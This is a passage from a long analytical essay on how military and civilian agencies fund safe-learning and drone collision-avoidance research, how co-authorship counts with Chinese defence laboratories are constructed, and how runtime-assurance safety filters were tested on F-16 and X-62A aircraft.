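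Widder and colleagues also describe a pattern they call "one small problem". In a call for proposals, the Pentagon praises a method, names a flaw that keeps it from working in realistic conditions, and offers money to fix the flaw. In 2017 and 2018 it was harsher about deep learning, which is machine learning with large neural networks. It criticized the method's "crippling fragility", and in several calls it refused proposals that relied on it. In a 2021 call it praised reinforcement learning for its success at chess and Go but doubted that it would work on practical problems. A laboratory that studies safe reinforcement learning is already working on this sort of flaw, so it can apply for Pentagon money without changing its research much.

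This evidence is about what the agencies hoped to buy. Widder and colleagues didn't examine the awards that followed, and they picked documents to illustrate a pattern, not to measure how common it was.

### Why DARPA pays for safety

When DARPA (2017) launched its Assured Autonomy programme, the programme manager, Sandeep Neema, said that using autonomous vehicles in safety-critical military work was still "challenging and controversial". One way to show that such a vehicle is safe is to compare its accident rate with that of human drivers or pilots, but DARPA warned that this could take millions of physical trials, perhaps over decades, and that simulation gave little confidence about rare disasters. DARPA wanted evidence at the design stage that a machine would meet stated safety goals, and a way to update that evidence as the machine learned.

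DARPA's programme page, *Assured Autonomy*, explains that if the armed forces can't rely on a machine, people have to supervise it closely, which limits its benefit. More capable machines depend on machine learning, which is unpredictable and comes with no guarantees. DARPA funded safety research because the lack of it was holding up deployment. It gave priority to test problems involving vehicles of military interest, but planned to release the tools publicly for commercial and defence use.

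Companies took part as well as universities. *Assured Learning*, from the US software firm Galois, describes a framework for testing learned controllers and checking them while they run. A team at Vanderbilt University searched for rare failures and built detectors for situations unlike those in the training data, according to a participant's page, *DARPA Assured Autonomy*. The problem of unfamiliar situations matters a great deal for a drone that trains in 16 simulated scenes and then flies in a real wood.

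DARPA returned to the subject in later calls, two of which Widder and colleagues describe. Learning Introspective Control (2021) was a call for machines, including drone swarms, that could respond to events their designers had not predicted. Assured Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (2022) combined neural networks with explicit logical rules, and its call described trust as the key to military adoption of autonomy. The expected benefits included faster missions and "improved warfighter safety", which here means keeping soldiers further from danger. This is different from preventing drone collisions, though collision avoidance could contribute to it.

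None of this makes safety the main interest of military AI research. In *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, Konaev, Chahal and colleagues at Georgetown University (2020) reviewed the armed services' and DARPA's research budget documents for fiscal 2020 and found that most programmes on autonomy and AI didn't mention safety or security. Budget documents are summaries, so they may leave out some safety work. Konaev and colleagues thought the gap was a mistake on military grounds, because unreliable AI could weaken deterrence, make forces less effective and hamper work with allies.

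### The Northeastern award

In 2021 the US Navy's Office of Naval Research awarded $7.5 million to a team led by Northeastern University, with members from Johns Hopkins, the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Michigan. *AI can’t land a plane on the Hudson River in an emergency* (Ramjug, 2021), an article from Northeastern's own news service, describes the aim as machine learning that guarantees both safety and performance in unfamiliar situations. The team might test its theories on drones that protect coastlines. It also included biologists who study electric fish, because these fish change how they move to sense their surroundings better.

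Mario Sznaier, the engineer who led the project, explained it with a civilian and a military example. The civilian one, as Ramjug reports, was a self-driving car, which can't be allowed to learn by hitting people and so needs AI that is guaranteed never to harm anyone. The military one was a drone that has been shot at and has to determine whether it can still complete its mission and return. Both machines need a controller that can handle conditions outside its training, but for the drone, safety includes surviving an attack.

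The award is good evidence that the Navy wanted this research and that the project's leader could see a military use for it before the work began, but it is not evidence that the Navy used the results.

### A civilian programme with the same questions

NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme is the closest civilian counterpart to Assured Autonomy. It opened in 2023 with money from NSF and two philanthropic organisations, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. NSF required projects to address safety directly and ruled out those that would improve it only as a side effect of better performance on ordinary tasks. Applicants didn't have to explain how their work would help national defence.

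The NSF and DARPA programmes funded research on much the same technical questions: how to show that a learning system will stay within its limits, and how to detect when it has left familiar conditions. A reader could not tell from the mathematics alone which agency had paid for it. The first round of NSF grants totalled $10.9 million, less than one and a half times the Northeastern team's single award.

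Civilian money may also become scarcer. Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026) reports that the administration asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by 54.7% and defence basic research by 9%. The 9% figure excludes one-off money from a 2025 budget law. Congress decides the final amounts. If it cut both by roughly these proportions, the Pentagon would fund a larger share of the remaining research, and more drone laboratories would probably apply to it, whatever they thought of military work.

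### What a Chinese paper reveals

China publishes no equivalent of the Pentagon's line-by-line list. Defense One (2026), a US news site on military affairs, reports that the Chinese government says it allocated $569 billion to research and engineering in 2025. That figure is too broad to show how much was spent on drones, let alone on preventing crashes. Researchers tracing funding therefore rely heavily on the acknowledgements in published papers, where three kinds of support may appear.

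The National Natural Science Foundation of China is the main state funder of basic research in the country's universities. It awards grants through peer review, much as the US National Science Foundation does. Researchers at military universities win its grants too, but Chinese engineering papers cite its grant numbers so routinely that a number alone is almost no evidence of military interest. Grants whose numbers begin with the letter U deserve a closer look because they come from funds the foundation runs jointly with other bodies. Most of these partners are civilian, such as provinces and companies, but one is the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops the country's nuclear weapons.

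Defence key laboratories are research units that the state designates for military technology and places inside universities or the institutes of arms makers. Beihang University, one of the Seven Sons of National Defence, has had one for aircraft control. These laboratories often have neutral English names on the pattern of "Science and Technology on Aircraft Control Laboratory", so a reader who doesn't know the pattern can easily miss the military connection. A paper may list such a laboratory as an author's address, a funder, or both. A grant from the laboratory is better evidence that it wanted the particular research than an address, which only shows where an author worked.

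Equipment pre-research funds pay for technology that the armed forces may want in future weapons but have not yet built into one. The Central Military Commission's Equipment Development Department oversees this work. In the Pentagon's budget categories, much of it would count as applied research (6.2) or advanced technology development (6.3). Some papers name an equipment pre-research fund and give a project number, and some of the money reaches universities through a joint fund with the Ministry of Education. Of the three, an acknowledgement of pre-research funding is the clearest sign of military interest, because the funder's job is to equip the armed forces. But pre-research is by definition early work, and much of it never reaches a weapon.

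A paper that lists only civilian grants doesn't prove that a laboratory has no military funding, because researchers may leave out a sensitive project or publish nothing from it. This is also true of classified work in the United States, but the public budget and calls for proposals there make it easier to see what the armed forces are looking for.

### Europe moves towards mixed funding

European governments have mostly kept civilian and military research apart. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, described in May 2026 how that is changing. Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme for 2021 to 2027, funds only work with "an exclusive focus on civil applications". Its predecessor, Horizon 2020, had the same rule and helped fund Cano Córdoba's work on shields in Graz, although US military agencies had backed the first paper on that shielding method. Military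 research has had its own EU programme, the European Defence Fund, since 2017. Universities and institutes have joined its projects as partners and have led a few of them.

Under the new approach, called "dual-use by design", research considers and enables both civilian and military applications from the start. SIPRI attributes the approach's growth partly to European rearmament and partly to the example of Ukraine, which has brought civilian technology into its military purchasing, above all for drones. In December 2025 the EU opened its Accelerator to military and dual-use firms. The Accelerator backs start-ups with technology close to market, which excludes universities but not companies founded by their researchers. The European Commission has also proposed letting the next Horizon programme, for 2028 to 2034, support dual-use work. *Making the most of EU research and innovation investments*,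 a report by advocates of the change, argues that the programme should be aligned with the European Defence Fund.

If that proposal passes, Horizon acknowledgements will become harder to interpret. Today a Horizon Europe grant is fairly good evidence that a project's stated purpose was civilian. After 2028, the same acknowledgement could appear in a paper from a project intended for a military user from the start.

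Other funders are also moving toward dual-use research. NATO has run DIANA, an accelerator for dual-use technology, since 2023, and some research organisations host its sites. The Swedish armed forces issued a joint call with the national innovation agency in 2024, and the Dutch defence ministry now funds dual-use companies that grow out of research. Most German universities have civil clauses, which commit them to research for peaceful purposes. A Bavarian court case ended in March 2026 with a ruling that the state may ban such clauses but may not force universities to work with the military.

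### The British study of 65 programmes

*Stop Killer Robots in UK Universities* (2022) reported that the results of 65 research programmes at 13 British institutions were at risk of contributing to autonomous weapons. Griffiths, Andrés Sánchez and colleagues wrote it for the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty to ban some of these weapons and regulate the rest. Student fellows searched public information between July 2021 and March 2022 and interviewed some researchers and university representatives.

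The campaign chose the 13 institutions for their relevant expertise and their links to the Ministry of Defence or arms companies, so the count can't be scaled up to all British universities. Griffiths and colleagues add that their list is incomplete and that they don't infer that every project on it is contributing to weapons. They also acknowledge that none of the ministry's projects at the time was intended to produce a lethal autonomous weapon, but they were concerned about work on the building blocks for one.

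The significance of the number 65 depends on the rating scale. A project rated "higher" risk has a purpose such as weapons, targeting or swarming, and is funded by the Ministry of Defence or a contractor that has developed military autonomy. "Medium" covers research in robotics, computing or sensors with dual-use potential, and the study's example is software for self-driving cars. Software that steers a drone around trees would easily fit the medium category. Because the funder is one of the criteria for the top rating, the study is not independent evidence that military funding leads to riskier research. It is more useful as a record of who funded whom. The campaign's position matters less for that purpose, because readers can check each entry against public records.

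### Australian defence money

*Degrees of Defence* (Stanley, 2025) surveys the links between Australian universities and defence for SafeGround, a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons. The largest sum in the survey is for the Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator, which the government launched in 2023 with A$748 million for its first four years and A$3.4 billion over ten. Stanley presents this as a boost to autonomous weapons research, but the accelerator covers new defence technology in general, and the total doesn't show how much goes to universities or to autonomy.

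Smaller programmes are more directly related to autonomous drones. The Trusted Autonomous Systems centre brings together universities, companies and the defence department to develop autonomous machines. One participant is Queensland University of Technology, whose robotics centre has developed camera-based navigation for vehicles that can't rely on GPS. In 2023 a defence-funded scheme backed a project by the University of New South Wales (UNSW) and the company Akula Tech on drone swarms that adapt to changing battlefield conditions. Some funding also comes from foreign militaries. UNSW's Canberra campus lists the US Office of Naval Research and the US Air Force's research office among its partners.

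Every public university in Australia belongs to a framework of ready-made agreements with the defence department, but no central public database records what each receives, so disputes over the figures are hard to settle. The University of Melbourne, for instance, has confirmed A$3.5 million in funding from Lockheed Martin for doctoral scholarships and research, but denies that it has a partnership worth A$13 million.

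### Why researchers take the money

Sznaier said he valued the Navy award because it guaranteed funding for five years, which let the team plan ahead. An engineering doctorate takes about that long, so a professor with such a grant can take on a student without worrying about the student's salary halfway through. He also pointed out that the Navy already had a large programme on the science of autonomy, so its interests overlapped with his.

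University leaders talk more about usefulness. Stanley reports that many describe defence partnerships as a critical source of funds and a driver of innovation, and quotes Attila Brungs, the head of UNSW, praising one defence scheme for its "real-world outcomes". These leaders had accepted the money and were explaining it in public, so they may have left out doubts, and their statements don't cover colleagues who turned it down. Widder and colleagues suspect that scientists also accept the money because the label "basic research" spares them some moral questions.

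Researchers can accept military money and still disagree with the funder. Sireesh Gururaja, one of the three who wrote that critique, was at Carnegie Mellon at the time. In the acknowledgements he says he appreciates the military funding that partly supports his work, and adds that it was not for this project.

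## Who writes papers together

Research papers list each author's institution, so anyone with a publication database can count how often civilian researchers write with people at defence-linked institutions. In September 2025, Strider Technologies' *From Innovation to Weaponization* reported more than 100,000 "instances" of collaboration between US researchers and Chinese institutions that work for the armed forces. The same month, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Fox in the Henhouse* reported about 1,400 Pentagon-funded papers with Chinese partners.

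Stoff, Sava and Eads (2026) found nearly 1,800 papers that US researchers had written with Chinese defence laboratories. The Center for Research Security and Integrity, a US non-profit, published their study, *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?*, in February 2026. For Europe, the Berlin think tank MERICS published an older count of AI papers in *AI entanglements* (2023).

| Count | Papers searched | Chinese partners | Total |
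|---|---|---|---|
| Strider | US co-authors, all of science, engineering and medicine, January 2017 to March 2025 | More than 50 defence-linked institutions | Over 100,000 pairs of authors |
| House committee | Pentagon support acknowledged, all fields, June 2023 to June 2025 | Any | About 1,400 papers, over 700 of them with defence-linked partners |
| Stoff and colleagues | US co-authors, all fields, January 2019 to July 2025 | 45 defence laboratories | 1,793 papers |
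| MERICS | European co-authors, AI only, 2017 to 2022 | Any | 36,951 papers, 16,386 of them with military-linked partners |

These totals don't separate out drone research, let alone research on preventing drone crashes. Counting drone safety papers would require searching for terms such as "control barrier function" together with "quadrotor", and the search would still miss papers whose authors call the same work "obstacle avoidance".

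### How one paper becomes six collaborations

Suppose two researchers in Texas write a drone paper with three at Harbin Institute of Technology. Strider would count six instances, because it counts every pairing of a US author with an author at a defence-linked institution. The House committee would count the paper once, and only if it acknowledged Pentagon support. Stoff and colleagues would also count it once, but only if a Harbin author listed an address at one of the 45 laboratories in their study. MERICS would leave it out because it has no European author.

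Strider counts pairs because a count of people would include a US researcher with twenty joint papers only once. But the number of pairs rises quickly with the number of authors. Although Strider leaves out papers with twenty or more authors, a paper with nineteen can still produce 90 instances.

The rule also gives more weight to fields where long author lists are normal, such as medicine. Strider counts 3,947 instances across 490 papers for the Army Medical University, or about eight per paper. For the National University of Defense Technology, where the armed forces do much of their engineering research, it counts 2,680 instances across 756 papers, or about three and a half per paper. The medical university therefore ranks higher by instances despite having fewer papers.

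Strider's ten most frequent Chinese partners account for about 96,000 instances but only about 21,700 papers, and in the paper count, papers involving two of the ten count twice. The Seven Sons of National Defence, universities with many civilian departments, account for about 85,000 of the instances.

Strider Technologies' *From Innovation to Weaponisation*, the British edition of its report, counts over 8,000 publications since 2020. The company's figure of 100,000 for the United States uses a different unit, so comparing the two totals exaggerates the gap. In papers per year, the figures are about 2,600 for the ten most frequent partners of US researchers and more than 1,500 for Britain.

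### Databases and keywords

Publication databases hold mostly international journals and conference papers. Stoff and colleagues used the Dimensions database, which the House committee also credits. Arcesati, Chang and colleagues (2023), who made the MERICS count, used OpenAlex, which is free. They compared it with Scopus, a commercial database, on papers by Swedish and Chinese co-authors, and the results were usually within 5% of each other. The choice of database probably matters less than the other choices.

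MERICS is the only one of the four that selected papers by topic. Its keywords included "anomaly detection", "active learning" and "algorithm", a word that appears in much research unrelated to AI. To remove false matches, Arcesati and colleagues kept only papers that OpenAlex had also labelled as AI.

All four counts include only papers with authors in at least two countries. The Zhejiang forest-flight paper is in none of them because all seven of its authors work in Hangzhou. A paper by a civilian laboratory in Beijing and a Chinese missile maker would also be excluded. MERICS reports that about 80% of AI papers by authors in China in 2020 appeared only in Chinese-language journals, most of them without foreign partners. Arcesati and colleagues and Stoff and colleagues both chose not to search China's main domestic database because it contains few papers with Western co-authors. That is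 reasonable for a study of foreign ties, but the counts therefore provide almost no information about overlap between civilian and military research inside China.

### Which institutions count as defence-linked

The total depends most on which institutions are counted. Strider's list has three categories: research institutes of the armed forces, state-owned arms makers, and the Seven Sons. The House committee adds several more, including seven universities with ties to the arms industry and every university that China's defence industry regulator helps to run. Stoff and colleagues count at least 58 civilian universities in that last group, including large general ones such as Shanghai Jiao Tong.

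Stoff and colleagues used a much shorter list. They started with more than 200 laboratories that they knew or suspected did defence work, and searched for over 300 versions of the laboratories' names. They then removed papers with more than 15 authors and kept only laboratories that they judged the Chinese state had officially designated for defence. This left 1,793 papers with US co-authors, compared with about 27,000 that Stoff had found earlier using a broad list of institutions for a similar period.

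| Papers with US co-authors | Number |
|---|---|
| Broad list of institutions, January 2019 to January 2025 | About 27,000 |
| Designated defence laboratories, January 2019 to July 2025 | 1,793 |
| Those that also credit any of four US federal funders | 313 |
| Those that also credit the Pentagon | 87 |

The last figure is a useful check on the House committee's, since both count papers with Pentagon support and defence-linked Chinese partners. The committee found over 700 in two years, while Stoff and colleagues found 87 in six and a half. Most of the difference must come from their lists of defence-linked institutions, because the committee includes whole universities and Stoff and colleagues include only certain laboratories.

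Some laboratories are hard to classify even under a strict rule. The State Key Laboratory of Powder Metallurgy at Central South University accounts for 285 of the 1,793 papers and 80 of the 313. Stoff and colleagues found only one Chinese-language source, a scientific paper, that called it a national defence laboratory. They included it because of other evidence, such as a 2019 version of its website that mentioned supplying materials for "strategic weapons". Yet they left out a Northwestern Polytechnical laboratory that describes itself as serving national defence, because they couldn't confirm its official status. There is good evidence that the metallurgy laboratory does military work, but counting it means applying the rule loosely.

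Using a different list, MERICS found that 16,386 of the papers it studied, or 44%, had a Chinese co-author at an institution that the military controls or has close ties to. The list leaves out Tsinghua University, which MERICS says does important military AI research, so a stricter count could be higher. MERICS includes Zhejiang University among its examples of military-linked institutions, for a paper on swapping faces in images, but the university fits none of Strider's three categories and has no laboratory among Stoff and colleagues' 45. If a European had co-written the forest-flight paper, whether it counted as "defence-linked" would have depended on the list used.

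Shares, like totals, are hard to judge without a baseline. The House committee found that just over half of the 1,400 papers had defence-linked partners, but the significance of that finding depends on what share of all Chinese research in those fields comes from institutions on the committee's list. If that is also about half, US researchers were choosing partners much as chance would predict. *Containment Breach*, the committee's companion study of the Energy Department, found nearly the same share, about 2,200 of 4,350 papers.

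### Years and dollars

Counting joint papers from an earlier date gives a larger total that reflects current collaboration less well. Strider counted from 2017 and found that joint papers began to decline in 2019. Stoff and colleagues counted from 2019, two years before a presidential memorandum tightened disclosure rules for federally funded researchers. They expected a clear drop by 2024 but found only a modest one. Papers can appear years after the research is done, so some recent ones may describe work from before the rules changed.

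Stoff and colleagues also report that at least $943.5 million in federal funding went to US research involving the defence laboratories. This is the full value of the grants the papers acknowledged, not the amount spent on the joint work. Nearly 72% came from the National Science Foundation, and many of its grants support large centres shared by several universities. A single paper that acknowledges such a centre adds the centre's whole grant to the total. Stoff and colleagues left out $247 billion in contracts for running Energy Department facilities because including it would have been misleading, and the same objection applies, on a smaller scale, to the centre grants.

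They describe their total as an underestimate because some papers name no funder and some grants had no public figures. That is a fair point about the missing grants, but it doesn't correct the overstatement from the grants they included.

The House committee's figures have changed over time. Its report gives about 1,400 papers, over 300 grants and over 700 papers with defence-linked partners. The committee's press release, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), raised the last figure to about 800. The Associated Press' *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military* gave some 700 grants worth more than $2.5 billion. Ten months later, in *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*, the committee's chairman, Moolenaar (2026), attributed about 2,400 papers to the same report without explaining the increase. The report's figures are the safest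 to use because it states what they cover.

### Who did the counting, and who objects

Strider sells data and tools for finding such ties, and it recommends that US organisations stop all scientific and technical research with the institutions on its list. Moolenaar used the House report to introduce a bill restricting federal research funding. The Pentagon has since ordered damage assessments of selected cases, according to the House Select Committee on China's *ICYMI* bulletin. MERICS, which received money from the German Foreign Office, instead calls for closer checks on partners and topics, arguing that cutting off AI research with China would do Europe too much harm.

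The House committee's count is not fully independent of the one by Stoff and colleagues. The committee thanks Stoff and Eads for data and software, and their co-author Sava is the committee's senior investigator. Any agreement between the two studies is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected studies would be. But Stoff and colleagues publish their laboratory list, with Chinese names and sources, so a critic can check each entry, whereas Strider profiles only a sample of its institutions and offers further details on request.

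The Chinese Embassy called the House report "groundless". The report had singled out a geophysicist at Carnegie Science, a research institution in Washington. Carnegie told the Associated Press that the work was unclassified, public research on basic properties of matter, funded by the National Science Foundation, not the Pentagon. If that is right, the case doesn't belong in a study of Pentagon funding, though it could still raise concerns about the partner.

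Research universities also object that a shared byline doesn't show how closely the authors worked together, or whether they had any real contact. They add that an author's listed institution may not be where that person did the research, because publication takes time. Stoff and colleagues accept much of the first objection, calling bibliographic data "admittedly a crude measure" and saying that many of the collaborations were probably informal. They still treat any work with a designated defence laboratory as a critical risk, even if its subject is civilian, but this is a premise of their study that their count can't test.

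According to their appendix, the 45 laboratories published 52,703 papers in the period, so US co-authors took part in only about 3% of them. That small share could still include important work.

### Papers on drones and other vehicles

Over a third of the 1,793 papers in Stoff and colleagues' study involve just four laboratories. Three study metals and other materials, and the fourth does computational physics at China's nuclear weapons complex. None of the four specialises in flight control. MERICS found that European and Chinese researchers often wrote together on computer vision and less often on robotics. Individual papers are therefore more informative about drones than the totals are.

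Arcesati and colleagues looked for papers with possible military uses by combining keywords such as "UAV" (unmanned aerial vehicle) and "target tracking" with their list of military-linked institutions. One 2022 paper they found applies deep reinforcement learning to a drone that tracks a target. Its authors worked at London South Bank University, Northwestern Polytechnical University and China State Shipbuilding, a state-owned company that builds warships. Target tracking is closer to a strike drone's task than obstacle avoidance is, although a drone filming a cyclist also does it.

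The same search found a paper on controlling platoons of vehicles, by authors at Beihang University, two British universities and a Chinese laboratory for vehicle noise and safety. MERICS lists it under "Co-authoring AI research with the Chinese military", and the military link is Beihang. Platoon control is at least as useful for lorries on a motorway as for army convoys.

The table below includes these two papers and five more that MERICS or the House committee used as examples, which cover vehicles, guidance, swarms or the mathematics of decisions. It also includes four earlier works on shields or learned flight for comparison. The first seven papers were chosen because they had already been flagged, so the proportion with defence links doesn't show how common such links are in the field.

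| Subject and year | Institutions named | Documented defence link |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that tracks a target, using deep RL, 2022 | London South Bank; Northwestern Polytechnical; China State Shipbuilding | One of the Seven Sons; a warship builder |
| Control of vehicle platoons, 2022 | Sussex; Glasgow; Beihang; a vehicle noise and safety laboratory | One of the Seven Sons |
| Positioning for underwater vehicles, 2022 | ETH Zurich; Wuhan University | MERICS classes the Chinese side as military-linked |
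| Decision delays in terminal guidance, 2019 | Salamanca; National University of Defense Technology; China Airborne Missile Academy | A military university; a missile developer |
| Detecting Markov decision processes, 2025 | Texas at Austin; Arizona State; Shanghai Jiao Tong; Beihang | One of the Seven Sons; US Navy and Army funding |
| Coordinating robot swarms, 2023 | Beihang and others | One of the Seven Sons; US Navy funding |
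| Searching for moving targets, 2023 | Michigan; Beihang | One of the Seven Sons; US Army funding |
| The original shielding paper, 2017 | Texas at Austin; Graz; Bremen | US Air Force, Army and DARPA funding |
| Forest flight with a safety filter, 2026 | Zhejiang; Differential Robotics | None beyond MERICS's classification of the university |
| Racing drone trained by RL, 2026 | Delft | The laboratory won a contest that Lockheed Martin co-organised in 2019 |
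| Shields for responsible AI, 2025 | Graz | None; the EU and the state of Styria paid |

The original shielding paper has some of the clearest military funding in the table, but counts of Chinese partners would exclude it. These counts were designed to find Chinese defence ties, so they can't show whether drone research is more military in China than elsewhere.

The Markov paper shows how easily a general method can be described as military. A Markov decision process is a standard mathematical model of a task in which each action affects what happens next. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party says such models have direct defence applications, including autonomous systems and electronic warfare. But engineers use them to describe nearly every reinforcement learning problem, so by that standard almost the whole field is military. The title of the Navy grant behind the paper,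 "Attack-Resilient Mission Planning for Swarms of Autonomous Systems", is much better evidence of what the Navy wanted.

Researchers can also collaborate on collision avoidance through joint projects. The annex by Arcesati and colleagues lists ULTRACEPT, an EU-funded project on brain-inspired sensing to keep vehicles from colliding. Northwestern Polytechnical was one of its eight Chinese partners. It also shares a laboratory, which appears to work heavily on drones, with the Technical University of Berlin and the University of Kent. Arcesati and colleagues call Northwestern Polytechnical the Chinese armed forces' main drone supplier, so both ties deserve a closer look. Neither listing shows that a method from the joint work went into a military drone.

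### What an affiliation can show

An author's affiliation with one of the Seven Sons justifies a closer look at a paper, but doesn't establish that the research is military. Strider Technologies reports that Harbin Institute of Technology spends about half its budget on defence research and that about 30% of its graduates go into the defence sector, compared with about 40% at Northwestern Polytechnical and about 15% at Nanjing University of Science and Technology. These shares are high for universities, but most graduates of all three work outside the defence sector. MERICS found numerous papers on medical and environmental uses of AI that Europeans had written with researchers at defence-linked universities.

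Individual cases are harder to judge when a database omits the name of the laboratory. Arcesati and colleagues point out that OpenAlex often records only the university. Stoff and colleagues say Harbin runs its welding laboratory jointly with China's main missile design and production centre. In OpenAlex, that laboratory may look the same as a civilian department at the same university.

MERICS thinks many authors with European addresses are Chinese nationals studying or doing research in Europe. A paper that looks like a partnership between two universities may therefore come from a doctoral student in Europe and a former supervisor in China. The universities need not have any agreement, but the student and supervisor can still share skills that a published paper doesn't contain.

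Affiliations can also hide military ties, because many defence laboratories use neutral English names. Of the 45 laboratories that Stoff and colleagues identified, only two use "defense" in any English version of their names. Checking the Chinese name helps, but some laboratories have removed military terms from their Chinese websites too.

A researcher's own work is better evidence than their university affiliation. MERICS describes a European mathematician working on target-recognition algorithms who was about to invite a Chinese researcher who worked on killer drones. The mathematician took security advice, and the collaboration didn't go ahead. The Chinese researcher's own work mattered here, and a list of universities would not have revealed it.

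Acknowledgements of military funding are also stronger evidence than an address, but they are much rarer. About half of MERICS's 36,951 papers disclosed a funder. Seven of them named China's National Defense Basic Scientific Research Program, compared with 16,386 that had a military-linked co-author. Seven is certainly too low a measure of military interest, since it covers only one of China's defence funds. Still, the gap shows how much larger the total becomes when an address alone qualifies a paper.

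A statement from the side that benefited is stronger evidence still. The House committee obtained a document, attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, about a US professor's twelve-year partnership with a Chinese institution. According to the document, the partnership helped China develop materials for advanced weapons and narrow the gap with leading countries. Whoever wrote it may have exaggerated to win favour, but they identified a benefit and a military purpose, neither of which can be learned from a byline. That case concerns materials, however, and the committee cites no comparable document in its entries on the swarm, search and Markov papers.

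## How results reach armed forces

A method for keeping drones from crashing can reach an armed force by several routes, each of which leaves different evidence. These routes often overlap, since the same researcher may publish a paper, found a company and help the air force test the result.

| Route | What passes | Work that remains | Evidence that would prove a transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open papers and code | Equations, training recipes, sometimes software | Rebuilding for another machine, retraining, flight tests | Matching code or dimensions, or an engineer's account of using the paper |
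| Spin-off companies | A working product and the inventors' skill | Toughening it and fitting it to military equipment | A military order or test of a product that contains the method |
| Patents | A description and a legal right to exclude others | Nearly all the engineering | A licence, or a military product that matches the patent |
| Procurement contracts | Goods or services | Integration, training, maintenance | A contract and a technical description that names the method |
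| People who move | Know-how that no paper contains | Rebuilding the work for a new employer | Records of what the person built before and after |
| Military laboratories | Software, test data, requirements | Certification and production | Flight-test reports and service records |

### From unconscious pilots to neural networks

The US Air Force does some of this research itself, under the name runtime assurance, the aerospace counterpart of a shield. In the F-16, it first used this method to supervise human pilots. In 2014 the jets began to carry the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which predicts when an aircraft is about to hit the ground, then rolls its wings level and pulls it up.

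In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on applying the same idea to machines, opens with this story. Its lead author, Kerianne Hobbs, worked for the Air Force. Her co-author Samuel Coogan had written the 2019 overview of control barrier functions with Aaron Ames, so military and academic work on the subject already had an author in common.

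The tutorial's main argument is that the checker works the same way whether a student or a neural network is flying. It compares each command with a set of limits and changes the command if necessary. Engineers therefore have to verify only the checker, which is simpler than the controller, and don't have to repeat the work whenever somebody updates the controller. Hobbs and colleagues call this a "near-term certification path" for autonomous controllers.

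Commercial aviation allows a catastrophic failure only if it is "extremely improbable", which the tutorial gives as one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by flight testing alone, without runtime assurance, would take a single aircraft more than 100,000 years. But Hobbs and colleagues don't want runtime assurance to excuse a bad controller, and say that engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself.

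Their definition of safety is also broader than in most drone papers. They list injury, damage, pollution and "failure of the mission" among the losses a safe system must avoid.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the hazards of a planned flight test in which a neural network would fly one of two aircraft in formation, with runtime assurance supervising it. A human pilot would fly the aircraft into and out of the test range. The network would have control only in clear weather, between fixed altitudes, and in scenarios that the team had planned and simulated beforehand. One candidate aircraft was the X-62A, also called VISTA, a modified F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft.

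### Learned pilots on the X-62A

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced in *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) that AI had flown the X-62A jet in close combat manoeuvres against an F-16 with a human pilot. The first such flight was in September 2023. According to the U.S. Air Force, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. ExecutiveGov (2024) reported that the partners included Johns Hopkins University and a computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

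An earlier AI pilot had beaten a human in all five rounds of a simulated dogfight, but The Washington Times (2024) noted that it had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe. Breaking those rules is harmless in a simulator but could kill two people in the air. For the real flights, the team started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and flew the two jets nose to nose only at the end. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory would say who won.

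The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. No one could verify a whole neural network from scratch at that pace, and Hobbs and colleagues had this situation in mind. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot at the Air Force's test pilot school, said that dogfighting was only the problem they had to solve to start testing autonomous AI in the air, and that the lessons applied to any task.

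*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the team took under six months to train a liquid time-constant network, a recently published type of neural network, for live flight. It also lists what the X-62A still lacked, including real sensors and opponents that don't cooperate. The Air Force wants the technology for more than 1,000 uncrewed jets called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, and the paper argues that testing on the X-62A is too expensive and slow to support that plan by itself.

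Part of the sensor gap closed in April 2026. Kohler's Air Force article *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a test in which AI used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the jet to intercept another aircraft. DefenseScoop (2026) reported 27 such intercepts in eight flights. A parallel programme put another supplier's AI on the jet and tested "enhanced safety rules" that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users. Kohler doesn't name the method behind the rules, so it is unclear whether they use barrier functions.

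### A university safety filter in a fighter jet

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes Guardrails, a safety filter used on the X-62A. Ames, a co-author, is a professor at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and helped develop control barrier functions. Andrew Singletary wrote his doctoral thesis there on safety filters. The team first tested Guardrails on a quadrotor flying at over 100 km/h, and the filter stopped the drone before it crossed an invisible boundary.

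Guardrails deals with a weakness of simpler filters, which may demand more braking than the aircraft can produce. It starts from a backup manoeuvre that the aircraft can certainly perform. For the jet this was a level 180-degree turn. The software simulates the turn from the aircraft's present position and speed, checks that it would end safely, and finds the smallest safety margin along the way. If that margin, h, is above zero, the aircraft still has a way out. The command that reaches the controls is then

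(1 − λ) × the pilot's command + λ × the backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how late the filter steps in. With β = 0.5, the backup manoeuvre has 5% of the control at a margin of 6, 61% at a margin of 1, and full control at a margin of zero. The pilot therefore feels growing resistance rather than a sudden takeover.

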